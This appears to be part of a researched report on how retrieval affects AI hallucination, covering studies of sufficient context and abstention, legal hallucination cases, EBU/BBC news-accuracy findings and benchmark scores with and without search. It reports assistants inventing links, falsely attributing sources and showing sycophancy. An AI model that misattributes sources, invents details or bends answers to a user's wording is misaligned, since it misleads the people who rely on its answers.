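When a search fails, the model often receives passages that are on the right subject but don't answer the question. Joren and colleagues call the passages "sufficient" if a reader could derive a plausible answer from them. The answer need not be true, so a page with a wrong date can be sufficient. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge sufficiency, and it matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. By this test, the passages were sufficient for 77% of questions in FreshQA, a set about recent facts, but for fewer than half in MuSiQue and HotPotQA, which require combining several facts.

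The table shows how five models from 2024 did on the 115 human-labelled examples. The passages were sufficient in 63 of them and insufficient in 52, so each question accounts for about two percentage points in its group.

| Model | Sufficient: right / abstained / wrong | Insufficient: right / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% / 11% / 3% | 10% / 54% / 37% |
| GPT-4o | 83% / 5% / 13% | 23% / 62% / 15% |
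| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% / 2% / 14% | 10% / 50% / 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78% / 5% / 18% | 8% / 73% / 19% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% / 3% / 25% | 10% / 56% / 35% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest errors when the passage contained the answer, but more than twice as many as GPT-4o when it didn't. A model can evidently read a passage well and still fail to detect that the answer is missing. Roig likewise found that models good at locating facts in long collections of documents were not necessarily good at declining questions about facts the documents lacked.

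Joren and colleagues also compared answers with and without passages. With passages, the abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Fewer abstentions are good if the passages contain the answer, so this fall alone doesn't prove that retrieval did harm. The paper also does not name the question set behind the figures. Claude's published accuracy with passages works out at just over 50% or higher on all three main sets, so it can't have abstained on 52% of any complete set. The abstention figures with passages may therefore cover only questions whose passages were insufficient, which would make them more worrying.

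*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary by two of the study's researchers, reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. But the first figure seems to cover all the questions and the second only those with insufficient passages. Those questions may be harder, which would explain some of the difference.

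Retrieval can also reduce wrong answers even when it makes a model abstain less often. Giving retrieved passages to the small model Mistral 7B lowered its abstentions on MuSiQue from 30% to 12%, raised right answers from 7% to 29%, and lowered wrong answers from 64% to 59%.

### Why an unhelpful passage is a form of pressure

A passage that lacks the answer counts as pressure if it makes a false answer more likely than the question alone would. Joren and colleagues suggest that any supplied text may raise a model's confidence. The text can also supply a wrong guess. For example, a passage about the British Railways Board that mentions 1997 gives the model a date that looks like an answer, when it would otherwise have no particular year to offer. The passage might also make the subject seem familiar, as a half-recognised name did for Claude 3.5 Haiku, although nobody has tested whether the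 same features are involved.

The instructions probably added to the pressure. In the main experiments, the prompt required an accurate, concise answer based on the search results, in a reply ending with "The answer is:". It included a warning that some results might be irrelevant, but no option to answer "I don't know". The prompt, rather than the passages, may therefore explain some of the missing abstentions. Developers often write prompts like this, so the problem is realistic, but it is easy to correct.

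Refusing to answer whenever the passages are insufficient would lose many correct answers. On the three main question sets, the best models were right 35% to 62% of the time with insufficient passages, mostly because they had learned the answer in training. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency judgement with the model's own confidence score to predict which answers were wrong, and withheld those. The share of correct answers among the rest was up to 10% higher than without this filter. For Gemma on MuSiQue, adding the sufficiency judgement did not improve on the confidence score alone.

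Fine-tuning a model to abstain worked badly. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, with the answers to 400 of them changed to "I don't know". The trained model abstained on only 1% to 2% of test questions and got about 75% wrong, compared with 59% before training. Gekhman and colleagues had more success with a similar method, but they changed the answers to questions the model could not answer. Here, the researchers chose the 400 either at random or because the passages were insufficient, without checking what the model knew.

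### Legal research and news

Studies in law and journalism show how such systems perform in practice. Most of HalluHard's legal questions come from *Hallucination-free?*, a 2025 Stanford study of leading AI legal research tools. Fan and colleagues put the questions to general-purpose models, so their results do not show whether the specialist tools have improved since.

Lawyers still submit invented material. AIMultiple, a technology analysis site, cites a database by Damien Charlotin that listed 1,598 court cases involving AI hallucinations by June 2026, with about eight more each day. That total doesn't separate lawyers who used a search tool from those who relied on a model's memory.

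For news, the broadest evidence comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. News is a natural test of retrieval because much of it is more recent than a model's training data. According to Çıtak (2026), in *EBU and BBC study finds AI assistants often misreport news*, journalists reviewed more than 3,000 answers and found these problems:

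- 45% had at least one significant problem of some kind.
- 31% had serious problems with sourcing.
- 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information.

Pew Research Center reports that 81% of answers had at least a minor problem. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* attributes this largely to poor sourcing.

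An accurate answer can count as a failure in these percentages if its source is missing or misleading, so they are not hallucination rates. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists invented links, false claims about where information came from, and articles credited to the wrong outlet. It also lists sycophancy, which it classes as excessive sensitivity to how a user words a question.

The BBC had run a similar study earlier in 2025. Between the two studies, the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own results fell from 51% to 37%, according to the EBU and BBC. In the later round, the share was about a third for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and about half for Gemini. Gizmodo reports that Gemini improved most on accuracy but not at all on sourcing, where Copilot improved most. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

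The latest edition is from October 2025, so it doesn't cover the newest assistants. The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025). The broadcasters are well placed to recognise errors in news, but they also have an interest in the outcome because they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

### How far search can replace stored knowledge

For short factual questions with well-documented answers, search can replace much of what a model would otherwise have to remember. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, which Fan and colleagues cite as evidence that the test has become too easy for models with search. About 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong, so there is little room left to improve.

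Search also narrows the differences between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports these scores on two parts of Google's FACTS benchmark:

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The gap between the best and worst of the three models is 46 points from memory and 11 with search. The two parts use different questions, so each model's gain from search is only approximate. Still, a model that scores far below the leader from memory can come close to it with search. A developer may get more from adding search to a small model than from paying for a larger one, at least for facts that are easy to find.

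HalluHard shows that retrieval can fail on questions that call for details from long or obscure documents. Even Claude Opus 4.5 with search failed to support about 30% of its cited claims in law, research and medicine. Newer models may do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model of that name as state of the art on browsing, but a model can find the right pages and still make claims they don't support.

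A model with search still needs to abstain because some searches will always fail, whether because the fact is unpublished or because the thing the user asks about may not exist. In a separate test without search, Fan and colleagues asked models about both invented and obscure real artworks and papers. The models abstained more often on the invented ones and tended to guess about the obscure real ones. Search should help most with the obscure real items, but only if it finds a page with the requested detail. A page that merely mentions the item gives the model even more material for a guess.

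Training a model to abstain remains useful after a developer adds retrieval. Even when Llama 3.1 8B had web pages to read, Wei and colleagues' training more than halved its wrong answers without reducing the number of right ones.
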